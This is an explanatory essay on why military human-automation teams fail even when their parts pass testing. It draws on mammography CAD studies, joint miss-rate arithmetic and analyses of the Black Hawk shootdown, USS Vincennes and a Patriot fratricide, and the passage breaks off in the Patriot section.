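# Team-level failures in military AI that component testing misses, and how to test for them

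## Why the parts can pass and the team can fail

Armed forces use automation to find targets, identify aircraft, steer drones and recommend when to fire. In most of these systems a human operator watches the machine, approves its output or takes over when it fails. The machine and its operators can each pass their own tests and still fail when they work together. The operator may misread what the machine is doing, follow a wrong cue, take control too late, or believe that someone else has control. Current tests often look at individual components and miss how people and machines perform as a unit, according to Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, which describes one method for testing such teams. Much of the research on these failures comes from outside the military, from aviation, industrial plants and hospitals.

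In a well-measured case from breast screening, British researchers in the early 2000s ran a trial of a computer aid whose software marks possible signs of cancer on breast X-rays. A human reader then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. Earlier evaluations had found that the software marked about 90% of cancers, and readers in ordinary practice catch around 80%. The trial, with 50 readers and 180 cases, found that the aid did not significantly change the readers' average performance. But the software missed only about 16 of the cancers in the trial, too few to learn how readers behave when it misses one.

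Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, therefore gave 20 of the same readers a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had left nine of the cancers without any mark and marked only the wrong places on another eleven. The readers caught 21% of the unmarked cancers, while a second group of 19 readers, who worked without the software, caught 46%. Four of the nine unmarked cancers were probably invisible on X-ray, and excluding them raised the figures to 33% and 54%. Of the ten aided readers who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before.

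The researchers designed the second study only after the first had surprised them, so they could not randomly assign readers to groups. They also deliberately overrepresented cancers the software had missed, so the percentages do not estimate what happens in a clinic. But both groups read the same films, and the gap between them was widest on the cancers the software had left unmarked.

Aided target recognition divides the work between software and human in the same way as tumour detection on X-rays. The software marks or labels possible targets, such as a vehicle under a net in drone video, and a human makes the decision. The percentages from the X-ray case should not be applied to soldiers, who work under more time pressure and against an enemy who hides deliberately.

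### Kinds of test and kinds of failure

A component test scores one part, such as an algorithm, a sensor, an interface or an operator's skill, without the rest of the team. A joint test scores the whole team's result when operators and automation do the task together. For example, identification friend or foe (IFF) uses a coded radio query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. A technician who checks on the bench that an aircraft's set sends the right reply is running a component test. Only a joint test can show what a crew does when it gets no reply, since the aircraft may be friendly but have a broken set or the wrong code.

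Military buyers also divide testing by its purpose. Developmental testing guides the design, while operational testing checks whether typical units can do their mission with the finished system. A joint test can serve either purpose, so engineers can try an early prototype with a few real operators long before a full unit takes it into the field.

Some of these failures have standard names. In an automation surprise, the automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) gives the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which software that the pilots had never heard of pushed the nose down. In mode confusion, the operator believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another. In out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity, a supervisor understands the situation less well and takes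 over more slowly after automation has been doing the task. A transfer of control fails when command of a system does not pass cleanly between people, stations or automation, and either two parties or none may end up commanding it.

### How automation changes the operator's work

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why good machines and good operators can work poorly together in the control room of an industrial plant. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate every task they know how to automate. The operators are left with what Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and they also have to monitor the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

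Taking over manual control is hard. Manual skill fades without use, and operators need it when something is already wrong with the plant and controlling it takes more skill than usual. They also need time to learn the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has just been summoned by an alarm has to act on minimal information.

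Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can reduce the need for constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it can no longer be controlled. And if engineers installed the computer because it can make decisions faster and take more variables into account than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

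The paper is a five-page argument with almost no data, but later experiments have measured several of the effects. It implies that an operator's skill score goes out of date. A drone pilot who lands well by hand in the week of the qualifying test may land badly after six months of watching the autopilot do it. Improving the machine can therefore lower the operator's score. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may require the most investment in operator training.

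Erik Hollnagel and David Woods drew a more general conclusion in *Cognitive systems engineering* (1983, reprinted 1999). They rejected the view that an analyst can take a human-machine system apart as if it were a mechanism. The operator works from a mental model of the machine, and the machine's design reflects the designer's assumptions about the operator. If the model or the assumptions are wrong, both parts can work as specified and the combination can still fail. Hollnagel and Woods proposed studying people and machines together as a joint cognitive system, a single unit that perceives, decides and acts.

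In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods applied the idea to expert software. He imagined a computer consultant that is usually right, and a human who feeds it data and filters out its bad answers. The human is responsible but can only accept or reject its answers. Woods saw a danger that users would fall into rejecting or accepting everything. He also reported mathematical analyses of an automatic detector followed by a human judge. They showed that a detector that is sensitive when tested alone quickly loses its value to the human if it is biased towards reporting events or towards not reporting them.

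By 2005, when Hollnagel and Woods published *Joint Cognitive Systems*, the argument also covered the machine. As Hollnagel and Dekker put it, an analyst has to look at the functioning of the machine and the person together. All these authors reject the assumption that a machine can take over one piece of the work and leave the rest unchanged. Woods (2002) called this the "Substitution Myth" in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) objected on the same ground to lists of what people and machines each do better, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines.

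Woods took one of his examples from Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner's history of the 1991 Gulf War. Much of the equipment in that war was supposed to ease the operator's burden, but commanders used nearly every such advance to ask their people to do more, faster and in more complex ways. A test of the same equipment at the old tempo would not have measured the work operators now had to do.

Hollnagel and Dekker state the argument's main limit, which is that substitution does work where the parts do not interact. A more reliable radio that the crew uses just as it used the old one needs little testing with the crew, but software that decides which contacts the crew will look at needs a lot.

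### The arithmetic of a joint miss

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, wrote the problem down as a formula. In their model the human always makes the final decision, so the team misses a target whenever the human does. That can happen after the aid has missed the target or after the aid has marked it:

P(team misses) = P(aid misses) × P(operator misses, given that the aid missed) + P(aid detects) × P(operator misses, given that the aid detected)

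Suppose for simplicity that the operator confirms every correct cue. The second line of the sum is then zero, and what remains is:

Joint miss rate = P(aid misses) × P(operator misses, given that the aid missed)

An aid might miss 5% of targets in its component test, and an operator working alone might miss 10%. If their misses are independent, the team misses 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. But if the operator relies on the aid and searches unmarked images less carefully, they might miss 60% of the targets that the aid missed. The team then misses 3%, six times as many. If the programme's limit is 1%, the team would pass when judged by the separate scores but fail in use.

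The operator's misses can be correlated with the aid's even if the operator ignores the aid entirely, because the same targets may be hard for both. Suppose one target in ten is camouflaged. The aid misses 32% of the camouflaged targets and 2% of the others, which averages 5%. The operator misses 55% and 5%, which averages 10%. Both component scores are the same as before, but the team now misses 1.85% of targets.

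| Situation | Operator's miss rate on targets the aid missed | Team's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 10% | 0.5% |
| Same targets hard for both | 37% | 1.85% |
| Operator relies on the aid | 60% | 3% |

Even the worst of these teams misses fewer targets than the aid alone or the operator alone. This result assumes that the operator never rejects a correct cue. If the relying operator rejects just over 2% of correct cues, the team misses more targets than the aid would by itself.

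The breast-screening figures show that readers and the software found some of the same cancers hard to detect, and they suggest that readers also relied on the software. Readers without the software missed 10% of the cancers it had marked correctly and an average of about 43% of the 20 it had missed. These readers never saw its marks, so the difference comes from the cases themselves. Readers with the software missed about 61% of the same 20 cancers. Excluding the six that were probably invisible, readers missed about 38% without the software and 53% with it.

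Separate tests of the aid and the operator do not measure how often, under working conditions, the operator misses the targets that the aid misses. Testing each alone on the same targets and comparing the results target by target can show whether both struggle with the same ones. It cannot show reliance, because an operator working alone has no aid to rely on. For a similar reason, Strigini and colleagues doubted that the abundant records of unaided readers could supply the numbers for aided ones.

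### Is it operator error under another name?

An engineer may reply that the operator is a component too. The readers were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, and the software was meant only to point out places worth examining, never to clear a patient. On this view, a reader who took an unmarked film for a healthy one was misusing the tool, and the "team failure" is operator error, to be fixed by selection and training. The results give this some support, since who was reading mattered a good deal. The best of the aided readers caught 70% of the cancers and the worst 27%. Strigini and colleagues also treat the reader as a component with a probability of failure.

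The engineer will find it hard to put a reusable number on that probability. A valve's failure rate can go into a handbook and be used for the next plant of the same kind, but there is good reason to expect the readers' miss rate to change with the software. On the 20 cancers, it was about 43% without this tool and 61% with it. The tool put about two marks on the average case, many of them on harmless features, so a mark carried little information and a film without marks carried more. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that it may be rational to be reassured by the absence of marks from such a tool. A later paper by Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, warned that the term "over-reliance" can reflect a misunderstanding of what is happening.

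Suppose the manufacturer now adjusts the software to place fewer false marks. The absence of marks on a film is then different evidence than it was before, and the readers' miss rate will probably change even though nobody has retrained or replaced a reader. The order of work can also change the miss rate. Strigini and colleagues thought that readers who judge the film before looking at the marks would be less prone to bias, but slower, than readers who take in both together. They doubted that readers would keep to the slower procedure just because they were told to. The error rate is therefore a property of the operator and machine together, under a given procedure.

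Woods observed that operators adapt to awkward technology and work around it, which hides its problems from the people who later review an accident and blame human error. An organisation that accepts that conclusion will retrain the crew and leave the machine's settings alone. A commander can still hold a negligent operator responsible, but the tester needs to know whether the next competent operator would make the same mistake.

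Newer software has not removed the problem. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Pesapane and colleagues in which about one in five manipulated cases led radiologists to a biased decision, even when heatmaps showed which parts of the image the AI had weighted.

### What component tests are good for

A component test is the easiest way to measure the aid's own miss rate, which is one of the two numbers in the short formula. Software can work through many thousands of images without a crew present, so a tester can break the miss rate down by terrain, weather and range. A joint trial yields far fewer decisions, and each one takes up operators' time. Component results can also rule out a design early. If operators miss 60% of the targets the aid misses, and the programme allows the team to miss 1% of targets, an aid that misses more than about 1.7% cannot meet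 the limit.

Component tests also help to explain failures. In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing for the Pentagon's operational test office, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) advise testers to measure the human, the machine and the team, because a weak sensor or poor training may cause a failure of teamwork. They add that mission results alone can hide weaknesses, since a team may succeed even though one member performed badly. Their claim that nobody can predict a team's performance from knowledge of its individual members is slightly overstated. The formula does predict it once testers know how often the operator misses what the aid misses, but they can only measure that rate in a joint test.

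A good component score does not show that a system is ready for use. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes software for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand. The clinics' surroundings and working conditions caused the problems, which the researchers discovered only in the field.

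Component tests also provide cases for joint tests. The original screening trial had 180 cases, but the software missed so few cancers that the trial revealed little about how readers handled its misses. Alberdi and colleagues could build a set in which the software missed 20 of 30 cancers because the manufacturer had a record of its output on every case. A military tester who keeps every target that the aid missed in its component test can show those targets to operators in a joint test.

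## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown: an accident with almost no failed parts

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear and the F-15 pilots were experienced. An AWACS, a radar aircraft that acts as an airborne control tower, was responsible for both flights. All five aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which the United States and its allies had set up after the 1991 Gulf War to protect Kurdish refugees. Its fighters kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel.

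In *Engineering a Safer World*, the engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) used the case to show how such a disaster can happen when almost every piece of equipment works. She drew on the official accident report, two books and a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

### The morning of 14 April

Aboard the AWACS, an enroute controller handled aircraft on their way to and from the no-fly zone, and a zone controller handled those inside it. Both worked under a senior director. A surveillance officer ran the section that tracked unidentified aircraft. An officer known as the Airborne Command Element represented the operation's commanders and could order fighters to break off an attack.

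At 9:21 the Black Hawks entered the zone, and their crews called the enroute controller. A few minutes later they landed at Zakhu, a village just inside Iraq where the Army had a forward headquarters. The crews had kept the radio frequency and IFF code they used in Turkey, although aircraft entering the zone had to change both. The code for Mode I, a general identification signal, was 42 outside the zone and 52 inside it.

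At 9:54 the helicopters took off again with a party of senior officers and officials. The pilots told the enroute controller that they were flying from "Whiskey" to "Lima", the code names for Zakhu and for Irbil, a town deep inside the zone. The controller resumed tracking them.

At about 10:11 the Black Hawks flew into mountain valleys, and their radar and IFF returns faded from the AWACS screens. The computer kept moving their track at its last known speed and heading, but without the letter H that marked it as a helicopter. The surveillance officer placed an "attention arrow" on the senior director's screen at the helicopters' last known position, and a light on the console began to blink. The senior director did not respond, and after 60 seconds the system removed both the arrow and the light.

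At 10:15 the lead F-15 pilot checked in with the Airborne Command Element, who told him that nothing relevant had changed since his briefing. The F-15s entered the zone at 10:20 to search it for hostile aircraft before anyone else came in. A minute later the enroute controller deleted the helicopters' track.

At 10:22 the lead pilot's radar picked up a slow, low-flying aircraft about 40 nautical miles away. He queried it on Mode I, saw no friendly reply and reported the contact to the AWACS. The zone controller answered "clean there", meaning he had no radar contact at that spot. The pilot then tried Mode IV, an encrypted signal. The friendly symbol appeared for about a second, then vanished for the remaining four or five seconds of the query.

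Three minutes after his first call, he reported the contact again, and this time the controller answered "hits there", meaning that there were radar returns at that spot. If the controller had identified them as friendly, he would have said "paint there". By then the AWACS was also receiving IFF replies from the helicopters, but nobody told the fighter pilots that friendly helicopters were in the area.

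The lead pilot flew past the helicopters once, at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side and 300 feet above them. He later said he glanced at them three times, for less than 1.25 seconds each, while avoiding the mountains and pulling out a booklet of silhouettes. He identified the aircraft as Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. His wingman made a single pass from farther away, saw the helicopters for two or three seconds and called "tally two". The lead pilot took this as confirmation, but the wingman later testified that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. The lead pilot told the AWACS that he was engaging, tried Mode I once more without a reply, and fired. The wingman shot down the other helicopter. According to Leveson, the encounter lasted seven minutes.

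### How each picture of the airspace went wrong

Leveson analysed the accident with STAMP, her accident model, which attributes accidents to poorly controlled interactions as well as to broken parts. Its basic unit is a control loop, in which a controller (a person or a computer) sends commands to a process and receives feedback about the result. To choose the next command, the controller needs a process model, which is a picture of the process's current state and how that state can change. A thermostat's process model holds little more than the current temperature and the desired one. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the thermostat registers the room as warmer than it is and lets it go cold, even though every part still works.

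Control loops are stacked in levels. In this case, pilots controlled aircraft, the AWACS crew directed pilots, and commanders on the ground set the rules for everyone. Each level had to enforce safety constraints, such as the rule that fighters must not fire on friendly aircraft. After an accident in which a constraint was broken, the analyst asks what each controller believed at the time and what feedback might have corrected any mistaken beliefs.

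The F-15 pilots believed that no friendly helicopters were in the zone. The operation's written orders barred coalition aircraft from entering the zone until the fighters had searched it. Neither the schedule strapped to the pilots' knees nor the morning briefing mentioned the Black Hawks, and the full daily order gave only "as required" for their take-off times. Two officers then told the lead pilot by radio that there was nothing new, and the zone controller told him "clean there". In Leveson's explanation, the pilots believed what they had been told. People tend to interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believe, and they give up a belief more slowly when more sources have supported it.

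The operation's commanding general had approved the helicopter flight to Irbil the day before, but his staff sent the approval back to the Army and not to the Air Force planners. F-16 squadrons, which sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters, collected the Army's flight times on their own initiative, but the F-15 squadron across the street did not. Within 24 hours of the shootdown, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily order.

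The Black Hawk pilots believed that the AWACS was following their route and that they were using the right code. For at least two years the Air Force had issued two versions of the daily order, and the one it sent to the Army helicopter unit omitted the second Mode I code. Joan Piper, a victim's mother whose book is one of Leveson's sources, heard testimony at the hearings that the helicopters stayed on the enroute frequency as a safety measure, because they lacked the jam-resistant, frequency-hopping radios that the F-15s used. The F-15s could switch to an ordinary radio mode, but their orders did not list the Black Hawk among the aircraft types that required it, so the crews could not have talked even on a shared frequency.

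On the AWACS, the enroute controller thought the helicopters were still near the border. He did not know which town the code name "Lima" stood for, and he found the card with the code names only after the shootdown, in another section of the aircraft. The zone controller had never spoken to the helicopter pilots. The senior director testified that when the helicopters' symbol lost its signal, the crew assumed the helicopters had landed. The surveillance officer thought she was responsible only for the area south of the 36th parallel, while the other controllers thought she was identifying unknown aircraft everywhere.

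The Airborne Command Element also presumed that the helicopters had landed, and he expected the pilots to consult him before they fired. He had a radar screen, but he testified, "I have no idea what those little blips mean". He took the word "engaged" to mean that the pilots were going down for a closer look.

The operation's commander was also mistaken about how the operation worked, although he had done more than most to check. He had often flown as a passenger on the Black Hawks, where he heard crews report their positions to the AWACS and saw no sign that anyone was ignoring them. He also flew F-16s and attended briefings that included the helicopter times. He concluded that the AWACS was tracking the helicopters and that every squadron had the same information. His observations were accurate but covered only the parts of the operation that worked.

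An analysis that covers every level of a system will find many flaws. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, a shorter study of the same accident by Leveson, Allen and Storey, mentions an official's count of more than 130 mistakes. STAMP sorts such a list by showing who needed which information, but it does not rank the mistakes by how much each contributed. Testers who cannot try everything need some ranking, and STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, helps them choose what to test.

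### Practical drift and a rival analysis

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), a book based on his doctoral thesis about the accident, the Army officer Scott Snook attributed the shootdown to practical drift, his term for the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. People find a rule cumbersome and adapt it to their own work. These adaptations save time and do no harm as long as different groups rarely depend on one another. When the groups suddenly have to work together, each expects the others to follow the written rules, but some of them stopped doing so long ago.

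The handling of helicopters on the AWACS fits this description well. Under the formal procedure, the enroute controller handed an aircraft over to the zone controller when it crossed the border. Most helicopter flights went only to Zakhu, so two handovers in a short time seemed wasteful, and enroute controllers kept control of the helicopters. That worked until a flight went on to Irbil. The controllers also acknowledged that Army helicopters had been sending the wrong code for months and that nobody had corrected them. The F-15 pilots relied on the written rule that nobody entered the zone before them, although commanders had long exempted the helicopters from it.

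Drift does not explain everything. The helicopter crews used code 42 because they were following the order they had received. Leveson also found that the AWACS crews had no written guidance on controlling helicopters in the zone, and one controller testified that the handover procedure applied only to fighters. If so, there was no helicopter procedure to drift from. Leveson uses a broader term, asynchronous evolution, for cases where one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. For example, when the operation's mission changed in 1991, an officer who had coordinated between the Army and the Air Force left, and nobody took over the work.

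Snook gave some weight to a broken radar console on the AWACS, which forced the enroute controller to move to a seat behind the senior director, away from the zone controller. Leveson and colleagues objected that enroute controllers normally kept control of the helicopters even when they sat beside the zone controller, and that this enroute controller did not know where the helicopters were. Their objection is convincing about the handover, but he did know that the helicopters had left Zakhu. A passing remark about it might have made the zone controller less ready to answer "clean there".

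Ladkin and Stuphorn (2004), in *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort*, present a second causal analysis alongside Snook's. They applied Why-Because Analysis to the executive summary of the accident board's report. In this method, the analyst starts from the fatal event, asks what directly caused it, and works backwards. A factor counts as a cause only if its effect would not have happened without it. The result is a diagram of boxes and arrows. Ladkin (2005) explains in *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs* that the method is claimed to be objective in the sense that different groups should reach more or less the same causal conclusions, apart from differences in how they read the list of facts.

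Even the facts of this accident are in dispute. An analyst would draw a causal arrow from the helicopters' wrong code to the missing Mode I reply if they accepted the board president's opinion, but not if they accepted the GAO's later finding.

The causal test can also exclude problems that a tester needs to know about. The different frequencies and the incompatible radios were each enough to prevent the fighter and helicopter crews from talking. Correcting either one alone would still have left them unable to talk, so an analyst who checks them one at a time would count neither as a cause. Leveson kept both in her analysis because she wanted to prevent the next accident, which is the better choice for testing.

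### Did the equipment really work?

Leveson writes that the physical components all "worked exactly as intended, except perhaps for the IFF system". A clear friendly reply from that system would probably have stopped the attack.

The accident board's president blamed the missing Mode I reply on the helicopters' use of code 42. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the review of the Air Force's investigation, rejected this. An Air Force task force had worked through the settings that the pilots said they had used. In some of the queries the F-15s should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever its code. The helicopters were sending the correct Mode II code, and the AWACS was receiving both modes from them while the fighters reported nothing. (Leveson and colleagues' shorter study attaches this finding to Mode IV, but the GAO and Leveson's later book both give it for Mode I.)

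Nobody has explained the Mode IV failure. The board listed several possibilities, including the wrong choice of mode, a faulty interrogator, wrongly loaded codes, garbled replies and loss of line of sight. Tests a few days after the accident found no fault in the lead F-15's equipment. The wingman's set could send a Mode IV query but could not display the test equipment's Mode IV reply. Two laboratories then took the fighters' units apart and found nothing that would have affected their performance. The crash had destroyed one helicopter's transponder, the device that sends the reply. The other helicopter's transponder had been switched on, but the laboratory could not tell whether it was fully working.

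The lead pilot's account also changed. On the day of the shootdown, he said his first Mode IV query got a positive reply. Nine days later, he told the board that the reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to a system anomaly. The task force's reasoning about Mode I depends on the same pilots' memory of their settings. A hidden fault, a wrong setting or a mistaken recollection could each explain part of the evidence.

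It is therefore too strong to say that no components failed. One AWACS console had certainly failed, the wingman's IFF set failed one test, and nobody can rule out a fault in the other IFF equipment. But a missing IFF reply, which has also been a factor in later friendly-fire losses, should not have been enough to bring down a friendly aircraft. The operation's rules allowed for a missing reply by requiring the pilots to identify the aircraft by eye and report to the Airborne Command Element. A perfect IFF set would have prevented the shootdown that morning, but the crews would still have been unprepared for the next aircraft that did not reply.

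### The case against the pilots

The GAO interviewed more than 160 people and gathered evidence that the accident board had left out. The operation's orders required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element. The F-15 pilots reported to the controllers instead, and the board's report did not discuss the omission. About a week before the shootdown, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an Airborne Command Element's order to stop chasing an Iraqi aircraft. The operation's director of air operations then reminded the F-15 squadron's representative that such orders were final. Commanders had already called a safety meeting in late February or early March about unsafe take-offs and refuelling, and near collisions.

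Officials also told the GAO that they saw no reason for the F-15 pilots to hurry, because the helicopters were slow and posed no threat to the fighters. According to the officer directing the mission from the ground, the F-15s could have flown back to Turkey, refuelled and returned before the helicopters left the zone. The wingman told the GAO, "We should have taken another pass". The operation's commander suspected that rivalry with F-16 pilots had played a part. They had scored the operation's only previous fighter kill, and two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s.

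This evidence, most of which Leveson reports herself, supports an explanation that puts more weight on individuals than hers does. But several of the officials who criticised the pilots' discipline had been under investigation themselves, and the accident board had blamed their command for poor guidance. The claim about rivalry is also a guess about motive. The Air Force maintained that the pilots had acted within the rules of engagement. *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement* points out that, if this is true, the rules themselves may have been seriously deficient.

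The GAO did not think its evidence overturned the board's conclusion that a chain of events led to the shootdown, and found it hard to say whether a call to the Airborne Command Element would have changed the outcome. The officer in that role thought the helicopters had landed, so he could not have told the pilots whose they were. But a call would have taken time, and in another few minutes someone on the AWACS might have recognised the IFF replies already on the screens. More discipline from the fighter pilots might well have prevented these deaths, but their haste does not explain why the AWACS crew, who had talked to the helicopters that morning, never mentioned them.

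The Air Force court-martialled only the AWACS senior director, and the court acquitted him. Both pilots received letters of reprimand, and the Air Force chief of staff later disqualified them from flying duties for three years. A joint test can recreate time pressure by sending a second flight into the area ten minutes behind the first, though it cannot easily recreate a pilot's ambition.

### What a joint test would have needed

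The accident board ran something close to a joint test, but only after the accident. It had pilots fly F-15s past Black Hawks to recreate the identification passes. The pilots could not identify the helicopters or see any of the six American flags painted on each one, though an inspector on the ground would have found all six in place. The recognition training for the F-15 pilots in the shootdown had a similar gap. Only 5% of the slides in their last session showed helicopters, and the Army had taken its photographs from the ground, an angle fighter pilots never see. None of the pictures showed a Black Hawk with the extra fuel tanks that made it look more like a Hind.

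Before the accident, the AWACS crew's simulator training came closest to a team-level test. Crews had to complete two three-hour sessions before deploying. This crew had one, and several of its key members missed it. The simulation used old maps, listed no Mode I codes and left Black Hawks off the list of friendly aircraft, so even with everyone present, the crew could not have practised the situation it met on its first day in the zone. Two instructors flew with the crew that day to answer questions about local practice. When the F-15s fired, one was on a break in the galley and the other was asleep in the back.

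The conditions in the table are easier to identify now than in 1993, when any list of possible problems would have been much longer. All of them can be tested without live missiles. An ordinary equipment test might have found the radio mismatch and the fading radar returns, but it would not have covered the mixed orders, the unlisted flight, the first-day crew or anything else that depends on what people do when information is missing.

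| Broken link | Condition for a joint test | Covered by an ordinary equipment test? |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters and helicopters could not talk | Army and Air Force crews use their own radios and frequency plans | Only if someone pairs the two radios |
| Helicopters sent code 42 | Each crew loads codes from the orders its own unit receives | No, technicians load matching codes |
| Track faded and the arrow vanished | Helicopters fly behind mountains and leave a stale track on the screen | Radar fading yes, the controllers' response no |
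| Pilots expected no friendly helicopters | A friendly flight is missing from the fighters' schedule | No |
| AWACS crew had barely trained together | A crew works its first day with only the training it really received | No |
| Enroute controller kept the helicopters | Controllers follow their usual habits while a flight goes beyond its usual destination | No |
| Pilots misread "tally two", and "hits there" left the contact unidentified | Crews use their normal short radio calls without a script | No |
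| Pilots mistook Black Hawks for Hinds | Fighters pass helicopters with extra fuel tanks at full speed in a valley | No |

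## Air-defence crews and their automation: Vincennes, Patriot and Gettysburg

Crews who defend ships and bases against air attack rarely see their targets. They work from symbols on a screen, which a computer builds from radar returns, identification friend or foe (IFF) replies and reports from other units. The US military had accepted and fielded the systems on USS Vincennes, at the Patriot batteries in Kuwait and Iraq, and on USS Gettysburg before their crews fired on aircraft that posed no threat. On Vincennes, the computer had the right information, but the crew believed something else. The Patriot crews acted on a wrong identification by the computer. On Gettysburg, the crew did not know that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had failed.

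### USS Vincennes: a climbing airliner and a diving fighter

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a routine flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to the computers, displays and missile controls in the combat information centre. Aegis records its data, so investigators could compare it second by second with what the crew reported.

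Recordings described in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) show that the aircraft climbed steadily to 13,500 feet, flew at about 380 knots inside its assigned airway, and sent only a Mode III code, which civil and military aircraft both use. The crew of the Vincennes, however, reported an Iranian F-14 fighter that was sending a military Mode II code and diving towards the ship at increasing speed. The investigation found that Aegis "functioned as designed", and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

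The false identification began at one console. To read an aircraft's IFF reply, the identification supervisor set a "range gate", the range of distances from which his indicator accepted replies. He selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The gate did not follow the track unless he moved it by hand, so it stayed near the airfield, which the Iranian air force also used. His indicator showed a Mode II reply, a code that the crew's intelligence said Iranian F-14s used. The investigators thought the reply might have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit, and another operator put the label "F-14" on the large screen. The central Aegis computer never linked a Mode II reply to the airliner.

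The finding that the system "functioned as designed" is therefore narrow, because the design let an operator select one aircraft and read another's reply. A test with only one aircraft could not have exposed this, since every reply would have come from the selected aircraft.

The altitude error came from the way the crew shared information. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so someone had to read it from a small console display and say it aloud. A petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, used every gap on the voice circuit to keep the senior officers informed. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away or slightly less, he began reporting that it was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence had the same figures on his console and did not check them. He testified, "Data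 to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people."

Two Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment" as the explanation, meaning that the coordinator was convinced he was tracking an F-14 and unconsciously altered the data to fit an attack. The inquiry also thought he might have confused range with altitude, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes, but nobody could establish which explanation was correct.

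The airliner's track number also changed. Vincennes first tracked it as 4474, and then the ship's computer correctly adopted 4131, the number that the frigate USS Sides was using. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. A Vincennes operator called up that track for five seconds, while the aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner at 445 and 450 knots, well above its real speed. The inquiry ruled out a crossed track on the data link, and the similar speeds may be a coincidence. Even so, testers need to renumber tracks during a test to find out whether crews can keep up with the change.

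The crew was also in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. One of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, throwing books and loose equipment off the desks. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the threat. An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. Meanwhile, the officer coordinating the ship's air defence kept pressing the wrong button in the firing sequence. Another operator requested permission more than 20 times to light up the target with radar before the sequence was complete.

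The crew of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft and saw it climb, and their captain judged it no threat. The comparison with Vincennes is imperfect, because the airliner was not heading for Sides and the Sides crew was not fighting off boats.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors had mattered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft had left a partly military airfield, was flying straight towards him and did not answer warnings. The false reports of descent also began only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last of those reports "may have been pivotal". Both judged the decision to fire reasonable, given what the captain had been told. If the chairman was right, testers face a harder problem, because even with every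 report correct, the crew had no workable way to clear an innocent aircraft in the time available.

Crist recommended that the Navy measure human effectiveness in its battle simulations to see how overload and stress affected the people in them. The chairman wanted the large screen to show whether a contact was climbing or descending.

### Patriot: how a friendly jet became a missile

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army used its Patriot surface-to-air missile system to stop ballistic missiles. Patriot crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On 22 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet as it descended towards its base, killing both crew members.

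The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The system classified tracks by their flight profile and other features, including the absence of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because its programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The British board thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have.

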